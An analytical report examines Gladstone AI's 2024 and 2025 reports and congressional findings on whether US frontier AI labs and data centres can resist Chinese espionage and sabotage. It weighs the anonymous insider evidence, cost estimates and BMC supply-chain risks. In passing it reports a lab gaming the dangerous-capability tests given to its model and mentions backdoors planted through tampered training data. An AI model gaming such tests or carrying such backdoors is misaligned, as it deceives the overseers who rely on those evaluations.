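# US government-commissioned and congressional reports on frontier AI lab security against Chinese espionage

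## The reports, their sponsors and their main claims

Since 2024, a handful of reports written for or addressed to the US government have argued that American frontier AI labs could not keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, above all China's. Frontier labs are companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The two best-known reports come from Gladstone AI, a small consultancy that briefs US officials on AI. Gladstone wrote the first, published in March 2024, under a State Department contract. The second followed in April 2025. A commission and several committees of Congress have added their own findings. The 2025 Gladstone report makes the strongest statement about Chinese espionage but has the least official standing.

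### What a foreign service would want from a lab

The most obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Producing them costs a great deal, but anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training. Exfiltration is the security term for copying protected data out of an organisation without permission. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, the second Gladstone report, argue that a lab loses its whole lead in the expensive first stage of training as soon as an adversary has its weights. They add that running a model also takes chips, so the country with more of them might still get better performance out of the same model. But they also say that a country such as Russia, which could never have trained such a model, may have enough hardware to run a stolen one.

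Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or the resulting models better. They can be leaked without taking a file out of the building. Current and former lab researchers told Harris and Harris that some single insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. In Harris and Harris's hypothetical example, a model that costs $10 billion to build with public methods might cost a thief $1 billion. Their real example is DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer combined three fairly simple techniques for what they estimate was more than a tenfold gain. DeepSeek published those techniques, so the example is evidence of how much such methods are worth, not of theft.

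An intelligence service might also want to know what a lab is about to do. Harris and Harris suggest that the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does, because American agencies are not free to spy on American companies. This knowledge helps a service decide when to act. National security professionals described to Harris and Harris a sequence in which China watches a US lab come close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every task), copies what it needs, and then quietly disrupts the lab's remaining work while Chinese companies finish developing superintelligence.

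That last step is sabotage, which deprives the lab of something it needs, such as a power component, a cooling system or months of a training run. Theft leaves the original in place, so the lab may never notice it. A subtler form of sabotage is to tamper with the training data so that the finished model contains a hidden backdoor. Defences against theft do not necessarily prevent sabotage. Encrypting the weights, for example, does not protect an electrical transformer. But the two dangers are connected, as Harris and Harris point out, since a lab that loses its best-protected data centre may have to use a less secure one, where the weights are easier to steal.

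The usual measure of protection against theft is a scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. Its five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, each correspond to a class of attacker that a lab's defences should be able to stop. SL1 and SL2 deal with amateurs and with professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 should stop cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations and insiders, meaning employees or contractors who steal or leak. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state services, and SL5 should stop those services' top-priority operations. Harris and Harris count China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), its main civilian intelligence service, among the attackers at SL5. They doubt the distinction between SL3 and SL4, because states often train or back groups that look private. One security expert told them that the next generation of models could already need SL4,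 that reaching it would take at least 18 to 24 months, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings.

RAND's scale covers only model weights, so a lab could meet a high level and still lose an algorithmic secret through casual conversation or a data centre to sabotage. Gladstone and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), which runs a task force on SL5, both think the labs fall short even on weights. In its response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, IST wrote that most frontier labs remain unprepared for the most capable state attackers.

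### *Defense in Depth* (2024)

The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation commissioned Gladstone's first report. This account of the commission comes mainly from TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who are Gladstone's chief executive and chief technology officer, started briefing US officials on AI in 2021, but officials repeatedly told them that the subject was another office's responsibility. Late that year they found that the Bureau, whose teams deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, was willing to take it on. In October 2022 the Bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, and Gladstone won the contract. TIME, citing public records, put the federal contract at $250,000. The State Department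 did not reply when TIME asked what the Bureau had decided.

Accounts of the starting date differ by a month. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* and TIME date the commission to November 2022. beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* reproduces a passage, apparently in Gladstone's own words, that dates it to October, and VentureBeat also reports that the work began in October. A tender in October and a contract in November would explain both dates. Neither month quite fits the thirteen months the authors say they spent on the plan, which would put the start around January 2023. They may not have counted earlier work under the contract, since their bibliography lists a 2023 survey of their own as "Deliverable 2".

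The plan has three authors, the Harris brothers and Mark Beall. The brothers had previously run an AI start-up that went through Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley start-up programme, when Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, led it. Beall came from the Defense Department, where he was the first director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to Thunderbird's teaching biography, *Mark Beall*. By the time the plan came out, he had left Gladstone to start a political action committee for AI safety legislation, which launched the same day. GZERO Media describes Gladstone as a four-person firm.

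*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) is dated 26 February 2024 and was released publicly on 11 March. According to a notice on its first page, the document was produced "for review by the United States Department of State", its authors are responsible for the contents, and their views do not reflect those of the department or the US government. A government office therefore requested, paid for and received the report, but this does not mean the office adopted it, and the State Department was not obliged to agree with it. The report is also not an assessment by an intelligence agency.

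Little of the plan concerns Chinese espionage. The full document is 247 pages long according to TIME, and 280 according to a press release from Gladstone AI (2024). It draws on conversations with more than two hundred people in government, cloud companies, safety organisations and the labs. It addresses two dangers: that someone turns advanced AI into a weapon, and that its developers lose control of it. The thirteen-page executive summary lists sixteen actions under five "lines of effort": interim safeguards and export controls, emergency planning, safety research, a new federal regulator with licensing powers, and an international agency. The summary does not contain the word "China", and none of the actions is specifically about espionage, though the plan does call for security standards in general terms.

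Harris and colleagues give theft from the labs one sentence there, citing their own earlier deliverable. They write that the "prospect of inadequate security" at frontier labs raises the risk that someone could steal the most advanced AI systems from their American developers and use them against US interests. In the full plan they are firmer and describe the weakness as already present. They report that many of the labs' own technical staff privately judge security at many frontier labs to be inadequate against a sophisticated attacker making a sustained attempt to steal their intellectual property. This claim concerns poor defences and does not establish that anyone had stolen anything.

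The 2024 plan's discussion of model weights focuses on companies that publish them for anyone to download. According to TIME, the plan urged the authorities to consider outlawing the practice for powerful models, possibly with prison terms, and proposed that Congress make it illegal to train models above a certain amount of computing power. Press coverage of the plan focused on those proposals and on the phrase "extinction-level threat".

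Espionage received more attention in the months after the plan was published. In June 2024 The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone's investigators had found minimal security measures in the AI industry. It also carried Edouard Harris's second-hand account of a lab security official who did not seem to grasp the threat from China. The same month Gladstone issued a shorter guide for Congress, based on the plan, which still led with licensing, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers.

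### *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025)

The second report examines what a US "Manhattan Project" for AI would need in order to survive Chinese spying and sabotage. People in Silicon Valley had talked about such a project for years. The idea reached a much wider audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting superintelligence within the decade and a large role for the US government in building it. The Harris brothers spent twelve months on their report and interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers, former special forces soldiers and people who build data centres. Security was a secondary theme in the 2024 report but takes up more than half of this one's 62 pages.

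In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the TIME article that announced the report, Perrigo notes that the report neither advocates nor opposes a national project. That is fair about the decision to launch one, but the authors want better security at the labs whether or not the government ever starts a project, and they write as though a race with China is already under way. OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, dates the coverage to 22 April 2025.

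The public text does not name a client or funder, and it has no commissioning notice like the one on the 2024 plan. It gives the authors' names, the company's email address and a line about the redactions. Raw Story's *'Brutal gut-punch': Report details new national security threat posed by China* called the report "government-sponsored", but it was summarising Perrigo's article, which names no sponsor and says only that Gladstone consults for the US government. The confusion most likely comes from the first report, which did have a government sponsor.

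Gladstone appears to have produced the report on its own initiative. In *Securing Superintelligence*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, co-author Edouard Harris said the work started "in the wake of" Aschenbrenner's essay, because somebody ought to think such a project through before it was needed. He described only the earlier report as "state department backed". It remains unclear who paid for the work, and outside funding is possible. On present evidence, it is best described as a private report by a government contractor.

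Two features of the document may make it look more official than it is. Long passages are redacted with asterisks, and Harris and Harris explain that they "were specifically asked" to withhold details of certain attacks, but do not say by whom. They also told Perrigo that an unredacted version had circulated inside the Trump White House in the preceding weeks. The White House did not respond to his request for comment. Even if officials did read the document, that would not mean they sponsored it.

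The report's main claim is that "All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", where CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party. A footnote adds that other powers have probably penetrated them too. Penetration here means that a foreign service has people or access inside a lab, not necessarily that anyone has stolen the weights. "Almost certainly" marks a judgement drawn largely from former intelligence and defence officials. Co-author Jeremie Harris was more certain on The Cognitive Revolution, where he said of the labs' penetration that "there's just no way in hell that they're not".

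Other claims in the same document are easily confused with this one. Harris and Harris recommend assuming that the Chinese government already knows every algorithmic secret that the US labs know, and has passed them on to Chinese companies. They concede that they have no specific information about which companies those would be. As a rule for planning, the assumption may be prudent; as a statement of fact it would need evidence that they do not offer. About data centres they write that states could easily exploit existing weaknesses to steal secrets or do damage, which is a claim about what is possible. The OECD's monitor accordingly filed the story as a "hazard" and not an "incident", because the coverage it was classifying described no harm that had yet occurred. (The authors did tell Perrigo of one data centre from which attackers had stolen intellectual property, but they did not name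 it.)

The most serious allegation appears briefly in the introduction, where Harris and Harris describe their investigation of 2022 to 2024. They write that, according to lab insiders, state attackers were "regularly" stealing the weights of leading models. This would mean that the labs' most valuable asset had already been stolen many times. The 2024 summary makes no comparable claim and describes theft only as a risk created by inadequate security. The State Department's contract gives the allegation no added authority, because Gladstone published it a year later and relied on unnamed insiders, even if the interviews took place during the contract.

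The same report acknowledges that most labs have improved their security somewhat since the first report. Edouard Harris told The Cognitive Revolution that lab security had gone from "truly catastrophically bad" to "really bad". OpenAI disputed some of the allegations as outdated.

### The commission and committees of Congress

Congress also has its own sources of advice on China, including the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which it created by law in 2000. The USCC examines what the economic relationship with China means for American security and reports every year. The leaders of both parties in both chambers choose its members, who hold hearings and make recommendations but cannot make law. In its annual report of November 2024, the USCC recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people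 across most tasks. Harris and Harris, who had already begun their study, cite the recommendation as an example of growing calls for the government to help secure AI research. The recommendation is not a second, independent finding that Chinese agents are inside the labs.

The House of Representatives also has a select committee on competition with the CCP, which it set up in 2023 to investigate and recommend policy. It has no power to bring bills forward itself. That belongs to the standing committees, such as those on homeland security and on science, each within its own field. A committee report speaks for the members who adopt it, sometimes for only one party among them, and never for Congress as a whole unless both chambers act on it. The principal documents up to April 2025, in order, are these:

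- **26 February 2024** (public on 11 March): *Defense in Depth*, by Harris and colleagues. Written under contract for the State Department; the views are the authors' own.
- **June 2024:** the *National Security Policy Guide for Congress*, by Gladstone AI. A company publication based on the plan.
- **November 2024:** the USCC's annual report. An official report to Congress, with recommendations that bind nobody.
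- **22 April 2025:** *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Harris and Harris. A private report with no named sponsor.

The reports use several kinds of evidence. Much of Gladstone's case comes from interviews, nearly all anonymous, in which lab employees described the security they saw and former intelligence officers judged what China's services were likely to have achieved. A good deal of its material on sabotage draws on a visit to one working data centre in November 2024. Gladstone also cites a few public cases, including a former Google engineer's theft of AI trade secrets and a Chinese hacking group's attempts to trick OpenAI staff with targeted emails. Congressional bodies add testimony and the results of their own inquiries. Outsiders can check how Gladstone or a committee has used a court file or hearing transcript, but they have only the interviewer's account of an anonymous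 interview. The most important claims here, about penetration and stolen weights, depend heavily on interviews.

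## Interviews with people inside the labs

Gladstone learned most of what it reports about the labs by talking to people. For the 2024 plan, Harris and colleagues consulted more than two hundred people, including American, British and Canadian government officials and "formal and informal contacts" at the labs. For the 2025 report, Harris and Harris interviewed more than one hundred specialists, including lab researchers and executives, constitutional lawyers and energy experts. Neither total shows how many of these people had worked at a lab.

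The 2025 report gives one count of lab researchers, in a footnote on the chance that people lose control of superintelligent AI. Harris and Harris base their estimate of that chance on discussions with twelve current or former lab researchers, and add that those with a financial stake in a lab gave much the same answers as those without. They give no such detail for their security claims, where they cite "dozens of sources", "several researchers" or "lab insiders". A reader cannot tell whether these phrases refer to different people.

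Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that his team knew who the field's main contributors were and had already spoken to many of them. The team tried to reach every important body of informed opinion, including lab leaders and people sceptical of AI risk. At the top labs, it spoke to executives, policy staff, safety researchers and the teams that make models more capable. This is a reasonable way to learn what well-connected people think, but readers can't infer how common an opinion is, because the selection depended on whom the team knew and who agreed to talk.

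The 2024 executive summary and the 2025 chapters on data centres and labs don't include a list of interview questions, a rule for choosing interviewees or a standard of corroboration, such as requiring a second person to confirm each claim. The 2025 table of contents lists no chapter on method, and the chapter called "Scope of the investigation" is about the problems a national AI project would have to solve.

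Harris mentioned one outside check on the first report. Gladstone held workshops where officials and weapons experts from across the US government red-teamed the plan, looking for faults in its analysis and recommendations. Such workshops can expose weak arguments, but they are much less suited to checking whether one researcher described one lab accurately, which would take documents or a second witness.

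### Accounts of everyday practice

The first report claims that many of the labs' technical staff privately thought security was too weak to withstand a sustained campaign of theft. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, the people Gladstone interviewed included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The article also quotes the plan, in which Harris and colleagues write that without direct help from the US government, attempts to steal a model would probably succeed, "if they have not already".

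The staff were describing their own workplaces, so an engineer may well know how many colleagues can open the folder that holds the weights, and whether anyone would notice a large download. Engineers are less able to judge whether those controls would defeat a foreign intelligence service, because that depends on what the service can do, and Harris and Harris complain that the labs receive no regular threat intelligence from the government. The staff's opinion is therefore good evidence of weak controls but poorer evidence of how an attack would go, and they could as easily have underestimated the danger as overestimated it.

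Jeremie Harris told The Washington Times that lab employees took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks and worked there. It is unclear from the article whether he saw this himself or heard about it. The newspaper added that the habit was a bigger problem for researchers who work with powerful models. However, the largest models of 2024 ran on servers full of specialised chips, so a thief in the café would more likely have found code, messages or a logged-in account than a copy of the weights. Gladstone also learned of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. The newspaper's concern was that they might lose control of the AI, which is a safety problem and has little to do with espionage. Both stories are easy to believe, since working in cafés is normal at American technology companies, but at most they show that a spy would have had an opportunity.

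In the same article, Edouard Harris described a conversation, relayed by an insider, between a lab's security official and an AI worker. The account passed through at least two intermediaries before publication. The official had reportedly told the worker that the lab had no concern about Chinese theft, because no model resembling its own had appeared in China. The Harris brothers were baffled that anyone would expect a thief to reveal a stolen model. They have a point, since an intelligence service that stole a model to study it or use it in its own operations would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

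Still, the official's test has some value. In 2025 the brothers recommended assuming that China had passed all the labs' algorithmic secrets to its leading companies, which they thought probably included Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. If China was already doing this in 2024, those companies' public models should have benefited. An absence of strong Chinese results would therefore be weak evidence against such transfers, but the official was wrong to treat it as proof.

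The best-known anecdote is a joke that exists in two versions. The blogger Zvi (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, reproduces a thread that Edouard Harris posted when the first report came out. In it, Harris wrote that one lab "apparently" had a running joke that its security was so bad it did more for the AI capabilities of America's adversaries than the adversaries did themselves. In the 2025 version, a researcher told Harris and Harris that people at their lab called it "the leading Chinese AI lab" because "probably all" of its work was being spied on. Harris and Harris do not say whether this is the same joke or the same lab.

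The researcher was in a position to know that colleagues made the joke. The joke is evidence of what they suspected, and the word "probably" suggests they had not caught anyone. Zvi thinks the first version is "probably true" but does not attribute China's gains to spying alone. Chinese developers also gain without spies by training on the outputs of American models, learning from American results what is possible, and using models that American companies publish openly.

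Harris and Harris write that as far back as 2020, when they were still independent researchers, they were receiving updates on labs' proprietary training runs. They add that leaks remain extremely common. This named, first-hand testimony supports the worry that unpublished methods can leave a lab in conversation. The information they describe reached friendly outsiders who moved in the same circles. Their account doesn't establish whether a Chinese intelligence officer could have joined those circles, though the possibility is not far-fetched.

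Some insiders blamed their managers. Harris and Harris write that executives at some top labs were shutting down their own researchers' calls for better security. Harris and Harris generally believe that most lab executives underestimate what state espionage can do, but one former OpenAI researcher disagreed with them about that company. He thought its leaders understood the danger and did not care, because they expected at most a light penalty from the government, whereas a lab that slowed down to improve its security could lose the race to AGI. He also said the leaders knew that China had "probably penetrated them". But he called all this a guess and said he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. Harris and Harris deserve credit for printing both the disagreement and the caveat. Few of their other insider accounts separate so clearly what the speaker knew from what he supposed.

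Google DeepMind told House lawmakers in 2023 that it was rethinking how it published its work because of what China might do with it. A source close to the lawmakers who visited its British headquarters told The Washington Times that DeepMind's researchers seemed more focused on research security than academics were. This source is anonymous, like Gladstone's, and universities are a low standard of comparison. Still, security evidently varies between labs. Edouard Harris told the newspaper that it was far worse at smaller labs than at giants such as Google and Microsoft. Because Gladstone usually withholds the name of the lab, readers can rarely tell which company a story is about.

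### Two reported flaws at OpenAI

A former OpenAI researcher gave the most specific testimony in either report. He told Harris and Harris that he had known of several critical weaknesses in the company's security, and they describe two. The first could give users access to the weights of OpenAI's most valuable model. The second, in his assessment, would have let any employee copy weights off the company's servers undetected. He said that security teams and managers knew about both flaws but left them open for months, and that he still didn't know whether OpenAI had fixed them.

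This is much better evidence than the café story because it concerns a named company, a particular asset and an identifiable failure. Part of it should also be documented, since red-teamers reportedly found the second flaw and OpenAI's internal documents and messages recorded it. OpenAI could produce those records, or a congressional committee could demand them. If they did not exist, the account would be much less credible.

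The account has weaknesses too. The researcher learned of the second flaw later rather than finding it himself, and the claim that any employee could have used it is his own reading of how serious it was. Redactions hide exactly what the first flaw allowed, so readers cannot judge how difficult it was to use or whether the company would have noticed afterwards. Harris and Harris do not date either flaw, which matters because OpenAI has dismissed some of the report's allegations as outdated.

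If the researcher was right, the labs' problem was more basic than the debate about SL5 suggests. A company where any employee could quietly remove the weights would not meet even RAND's SL3, which should already stop insiders. A foreign service would have needed only one cooperative or frightened employee to steal them. Former intelligence officers told Gladstone that China pressures people who have relatives there to provide this kind of help.

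The researcher did not say that anyone had used either flaw. Harris and Harris argue in a footnote that if they had heard about the flaws, adversaries such as the CCP were likely aware of them too. This is possible, but the inference is weak. Gladstone had years of contacts at the labs, and it learned of the flaws because a former employee chose to tell it. A foreign intelligence service would have needed its own source, and it would still have needed an employee's access to use the second flaw.

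### The claim of regular theft

Harris and Harris devote one sentence to their gravest allegation, the insiders' claim that state attackers were "regularly" stealing model weights. The sentence does not identify a lab, model or country. They do not say how many insiders told them this or how those insiders knew.

The strength of an insider's claim of theft depends on how the insider knew. An employee might have learned of a theft from a record of an unexplained transfer, an internal incident report or an FBI warning. That employee's account would be evidence of theft even if the company had never disclosed it. Another employee might have inferred theft because the weights are valuable, the controls are poor and foreign services are capable. That inference may well be correct, but it adds no evidence beyond the poor controls that other insiders had already described. The insiders could also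 have been repeating rumours. Harris and Harris call Silicon Valley gossip "a surprisingly reliable source" on what the labs will do next, but predicting a product launch is easier than detecting a covert theft.

The other anecdotes do not fit easily with this one. Insiders could know that thefts were regular only if somebody had detected several of them. But the former OpenAI researcher described a flaw that would have allowed theft without detection, and the only security official in Gladstone's stories believed that China had taken nothing from the lab. The accounts as published do not support one another, though they can all be true if they concern different labs or if word of the thefts never reached that official.

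Gladstone's wording became stronger over fourteen months. In February 2024 it used the phrase "if they have not already", which left open whether any attacker had stolen a model. That June, Edouard Harris told The Washington Times that what American labs develop "is just being stolen on a routine basis", without saying whether he meant weights or ideas. By April 2025 Gladstone's claim was specifically about weights, and it attributed the claim to insiders it had interviewed before the first report came out. The change may have an innocent explanation, such as greater caution in a document for the State Department or a decision to keep the most sensitive claims for private briefings. But Gladstone published no new evidence with the stronger wording.

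Harris and Harris write in a footnote that later public reports showed the insiders' concerns were justified. The reports they cite include those on the emails to OpenAI staff, the Google engineer's theft and a breach at Microsoft. These cases show that Chinese hackers and firms were interested in American AI and cloud companies and sometimes got what they wanted. As Harris and Harris describe them, none of the cases involved the theft of a frontier model's weights.

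The allegation could still be true. A capable intelligence service would try to leave no trace, and a lab that discovered a theft would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Although the allegation is more serious than the account of the two flaws at OpenAI, it deserves less weight based on what Gladstone has published.

### Anonymity, selection and age

Gladstone defends its use of anonymous sources on the grounds that lab employees had good reason to be afraid. Jeremie Harris told TIME that many of those who shared concerns expected to lose their influence over key decisions if they went public. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. About a month after the first report came out, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. He had earlier written an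 internal memo criticising the company's security. Gladstone also declined to tell The Washington Times which labs had which problems, because that might have exposed its sources.

That is a convincing reason for withholding names, but it does not explain why Gladstone withheld so much else. Without exposing anyone, Gladstone could have said how many people were behind each claim, whether they had seen what they described or only heard about it, and whether anyone had shown Gladstone a document. It could also have said which accounts came from the same person. It is unclear, for example, whether the former researcher who described the flaws at OpenAI is also the one who thought its leaders did not care.

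Gladstone AI often calls its sources whistleblowers, and in its June 2024 press release it described its investigation as the first to collect and publicise whistleblowers' reports from these labs. The word suggests someone who has taken a complaint to an authority that can examine it. But Gladstone was a private contractor with no power to demand a lab's records, and Edouard Harris wrote in his thread that many of these people came forward on condition of anonymity. In the press release, Gladstone also asked Congress for stronger legal protection for such people, which might lead more of them to testify to someone who could check what they said.

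Gladstone's role also made worried employees more likely than contented ones to come and talk. Jeremie Harris told TIME that the project had become "a de-facto clearing house for the concerns of frontier researchers" who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. Much of what they reported did not concern espionage. TIME's other examples were a lax approach to safety, weak measures for containing a future AGI, and a lab gaming the tests meant to reveal dangerous abilities.

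Some interviewees were very worried. In December 2023 Gladstone asked "a handful" of frontier researchers how likely it was that 2024 would put the world on a path to an AI catastrophe. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent, according to Zvi. During a tour of one lab, a researcher discreetly took Jeremie Harris aside and asked him to recommend that the government nationalise frontier AI research.

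People with such views can describe a broken access control accurately, and one reliable witness is enough to establish that a flaw existed. Selection bias is a bigger problem for claims about how common something is. To judge the claim by Harris and colleagues that "many" staff at "many" labs think security is inadequate, readers would need to know how many people the team asked and how many disagreed.

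Gladstone's founders say they did not start with their conclusion. In the press release, Edouard Harris said that he and his brother, as former start-up founders, had been somewhat sceptical of regulating the labs until insiders changed their minds. In his thread he wrote that the team "went in looking for reasons to change our minds" and found the opposite. This is a reply to a charge of prejudice, but even an open-minded interviewer can hear from an unrepresentative group. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its revenue comes mainly from government, and it deliberately takes no money from venture capital or donors. That keeps it independent of the labs' investors, but its main customers are officials who may want more advice if they believe the labs are insecure.

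Zvi mostly agreed with the first report's picture of the labs, but he had held similar views beforehand and judged that the report did not present its findings in a way that should convince an informed sceptic. His criticism applied to the report's whole case about AI risk, of which lab security was a small part. A comment under his review, *On the Gladstone Report*, written on behalf of the report's authors, explained that the plan's limits on computing power were only examples but did not address this criticism.

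The testimony is also ageing. Former employees know directly only what happened before they left, and the insiders' accounts in the first report date from 2022 to early 2024. Harris and Harris concede that most labs have improved somewhat since then. Several researchers also told them that security had improved somewhat over the past year, but insisted that the labs still could not withstand a state attacker. These sources are more credible because they reported progress as well as failure. But Harris and Harris do not say which labs had improved or what they had changed, so it is unclear which of the older accounts still applied in April 2025. By the end of 2026, even their most recent interviews were more than a year and a half old.

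## Inspection of data centres and their supply chains

In November 2024, the Harris brothers of Gladstone toured a working data centre with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals to learn how such people would attack it. Large AI data centres hold thousands of specialised chips, along with the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. They also hold a model's weights while it trains or answers users, so both thieves and saboteurs have reason to target them.

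### The November 2024 visit

The site contained AI clusters belonging to a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that runs computing on an enormous scale. Harris and Harris do not name the company or the place, and it is unclear who ran the building. Perrigo writes that a top American technology company operated it, but Harris and Harris say only that it housed a hyperscaler's equipment, which would also be true if the hyperscaler rented space there. They found that security practices differed widely between hyperscalers' own sites and rented ones, so knowing who ran the building would help readers judge how typical it was.

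The visitors asked who made the fire alarms, which company had constructed the building, and where the minerals in the AI chips had been processed. Edouard Harris recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that they walked around asking what would happen if someone did various things to a piece of equipment. One visitor identified one or two operations that would close the site for about a year.

Security was uneven at the data centres Harris and Harris studied. Visitors and employees often found it hard to photograph the server halls, for example, but something else, which is redacted, would have been easy. They blame the lack of a common standard. Operators mostly follow the security terms in their customers' contracts, so protection depends on how much risk each company is willing to take.

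After the visit, the brothers spoke to people responsible for security at data centres that hyperscalers own and run. They do not say how many people they spoke to or whether those people recognised the same weaknesses.

### What the cost figures measure

Harris and Harris's best-known finding is that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than six months. This combines estimates from two people. A former special forces operator thought a strike could destroy a key component for less than $20,000, and the site's own security lead told the team that repairs would take a year, or at least six months. Harris and Harris withhold the method, and Edouard Harris said on The Cognitive Revolution that the weaknesses were still there.

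At those budgets, each dollar the attacker spends would idle between $67,000 and $100,000 worth of the $2 billion data centre. The owner would lose less than the full $2 billion, because most of the equipment would survive. If the owner spreads the cost evenly over five years (an assumption made here only for illustration), six months of lost use comes to $200 million and a year to $400 million. The owner's loss would still be about 7,000 to 20,000 times what the attacker spends.

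These ratios measure damage per dollar, not the chance of an attack. An attacker also needs a motive, a way to avoid capture and, if it is a state, a willingness to risk retaliation. Edouard Harris said that a smart person with some time and money could do it, so a government could work through proxies and deny everything. But if the attack is that easy, something other than cost must be stopping people. The brothers told Perrigo about only one comparable attempt, which they had heard about from national security officials and data centre operators. Somebody had tried to disable a particular component at a similar site and failed, but success would have shut the site for months.

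The operator's $20,000 estimate assumed that the attacker already had "all the necessary component parts", and the rest of the sentence is redacted. The estimate may therefore leave out something expensive or difficult to obtain, and it probably leaves out scouting and training too. A footnote applies the sub-$30,000 budget to a quotation that the main text uses to describe a different weakness, so it is unclear whether the team costed one attack or two. On The Cognitive Revolution, the brothers valued the facility at $10 billion, five times the figure in their report. The transcript also gives the cost of the operation as "$30", almost certainly a slip for $30,000. The written figures are probably more reliable than the spoken ones, but the exact ratio of attack cost to facility value does not deserve much weight.

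The estimate of the outage is more convincing. The security lead knew the site and had no obvious reason to make it sound fragile. His answer also fits Harris and Harris's account of the industry, in which many critical components are on back-order for years. The length of an outage would then depend more on the wait for a replacement than on the repair. Harris and Harris accept that the government could use special powers to shorten that wait considerably.

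One operator told Harris and Harris that "simple and cheap add-ons" would block the lowest-cost versions of the attack. They do not give a price for the add-ons alongside this claim. More expensive versions of the attack might still work, and the team found other critical weaknesses on the same visit. Even so, if a cheap addition can remove the easiest way to disable a $2 billion building, an owner has little reason not to install it.

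### From one site to the industry

Edouard Harris called the weaknesses "universal, basically" on the podcast, and the headline of Perrigo's article says that every AI data centre is vulnerable. Shared equipment is a better argument for this than a tour of one building, which cannot establish it. Data centres need similar power and cooling equipment, and a small number of manufacturers make several of the most important parts, so a weakness in one of those parts would probably also exist in other data centres.

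Redaction makes this hard to check. An engineer at another company cannot tell from the public text whether their site has the same weakness, although Harris and Harris offer further information on request. The experts are anonymous, so readers cannot check their experience, though it may well have been what Harris and Harris say. The published account describes people looking around and asking questions, but does not describe a test of the attack. Former special forces operators are good judges of whether a component is exposed, but may be less good at predicting how a particular site's guards and engineers would respond.

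Studies in this field can name the people they consult. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), a study of data centre protection published by the think tank New America, names five expert interviewees and two peer reviewers. However, people who describe a weakness that anyone could still exploit have a stronger reason to stay anonymous.

Data centre operators do not appear to have answered Gladstone's findings in public. OpenAI's reply to Perrigo was about its own security practices. Greg Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Perrigo that Chinese attackers were far ahead of the defenders at American AI firms, but the example Allen gave was criminals hacking into the chip designer Nvidia. The industry is paying attention to physical security. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront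 Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, David Britt of Salute, a company that serves most of the world's data centre operators, described an "incredible uptick" in enquiries. Salute sells security staff and technology, and the enquiries do not show whether Gladstone was right about any particular weakness.

Attacks during the 2026 conflict with Iran damaged Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and disrupted cloud services, according to PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026). Analysts cited by The Washington Times (2026) said that the United States and Iran had both attacked data centres in the Gulf region. In June, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) listed power disruption, physical attack and cyberattack as the most acute threats to AI data centres. The Gulf attacks show that states at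 war will target data centres, but they are poor evidence that a saboteur could covertly close an American site in peacetime for the price of a car.

### The baseboard management controller

An attacker may not need to visit a data centre if a compromised part is delivered to it. Harris and Harris write that most transformer substations, which supply a data centre's electricity, contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. They also state as fact that some Chinese-made transformers have contained hidden electronics, but their linked source is a news story from the Christian broadcaster CBN, which is weak support for such a serious claim.

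Their most detailed example is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small, separate processor on a server's main circuit board. It monitors temperature, voltage and power, looks for memory errors and checks the network connection. Because it keeps working when the server is switched off, engineers can use it to restart or repair a machine remotely.

The same convenience makes a BMC valuable to an attacker. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, explains that BMCs run independently of the server's operating system and can update its firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine. They can also change its start-up settings. Security software usually runs on the operating system, so it may not detect an intruder working underneath. Malicious firmware can survive an engineer wiping the server and reinstalling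 everything, and sometimes even replacing the disks.

One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of the world's BMC chips, according to Harris and Harris, though Jeremie Harris put the share at 80 per cent on The Cognitive Revolution. At either share, a flaw in ASPEED's products could affect much of the industry. The report says that ASPEED's chips are in every Nvidia DGX server, a standard machine for AI work, although newer Nvidia systems make the part easier to swap. Some newer ASPEED controllers also use an open-source processor design that Harris and Harris say has had very little security scrutiny.

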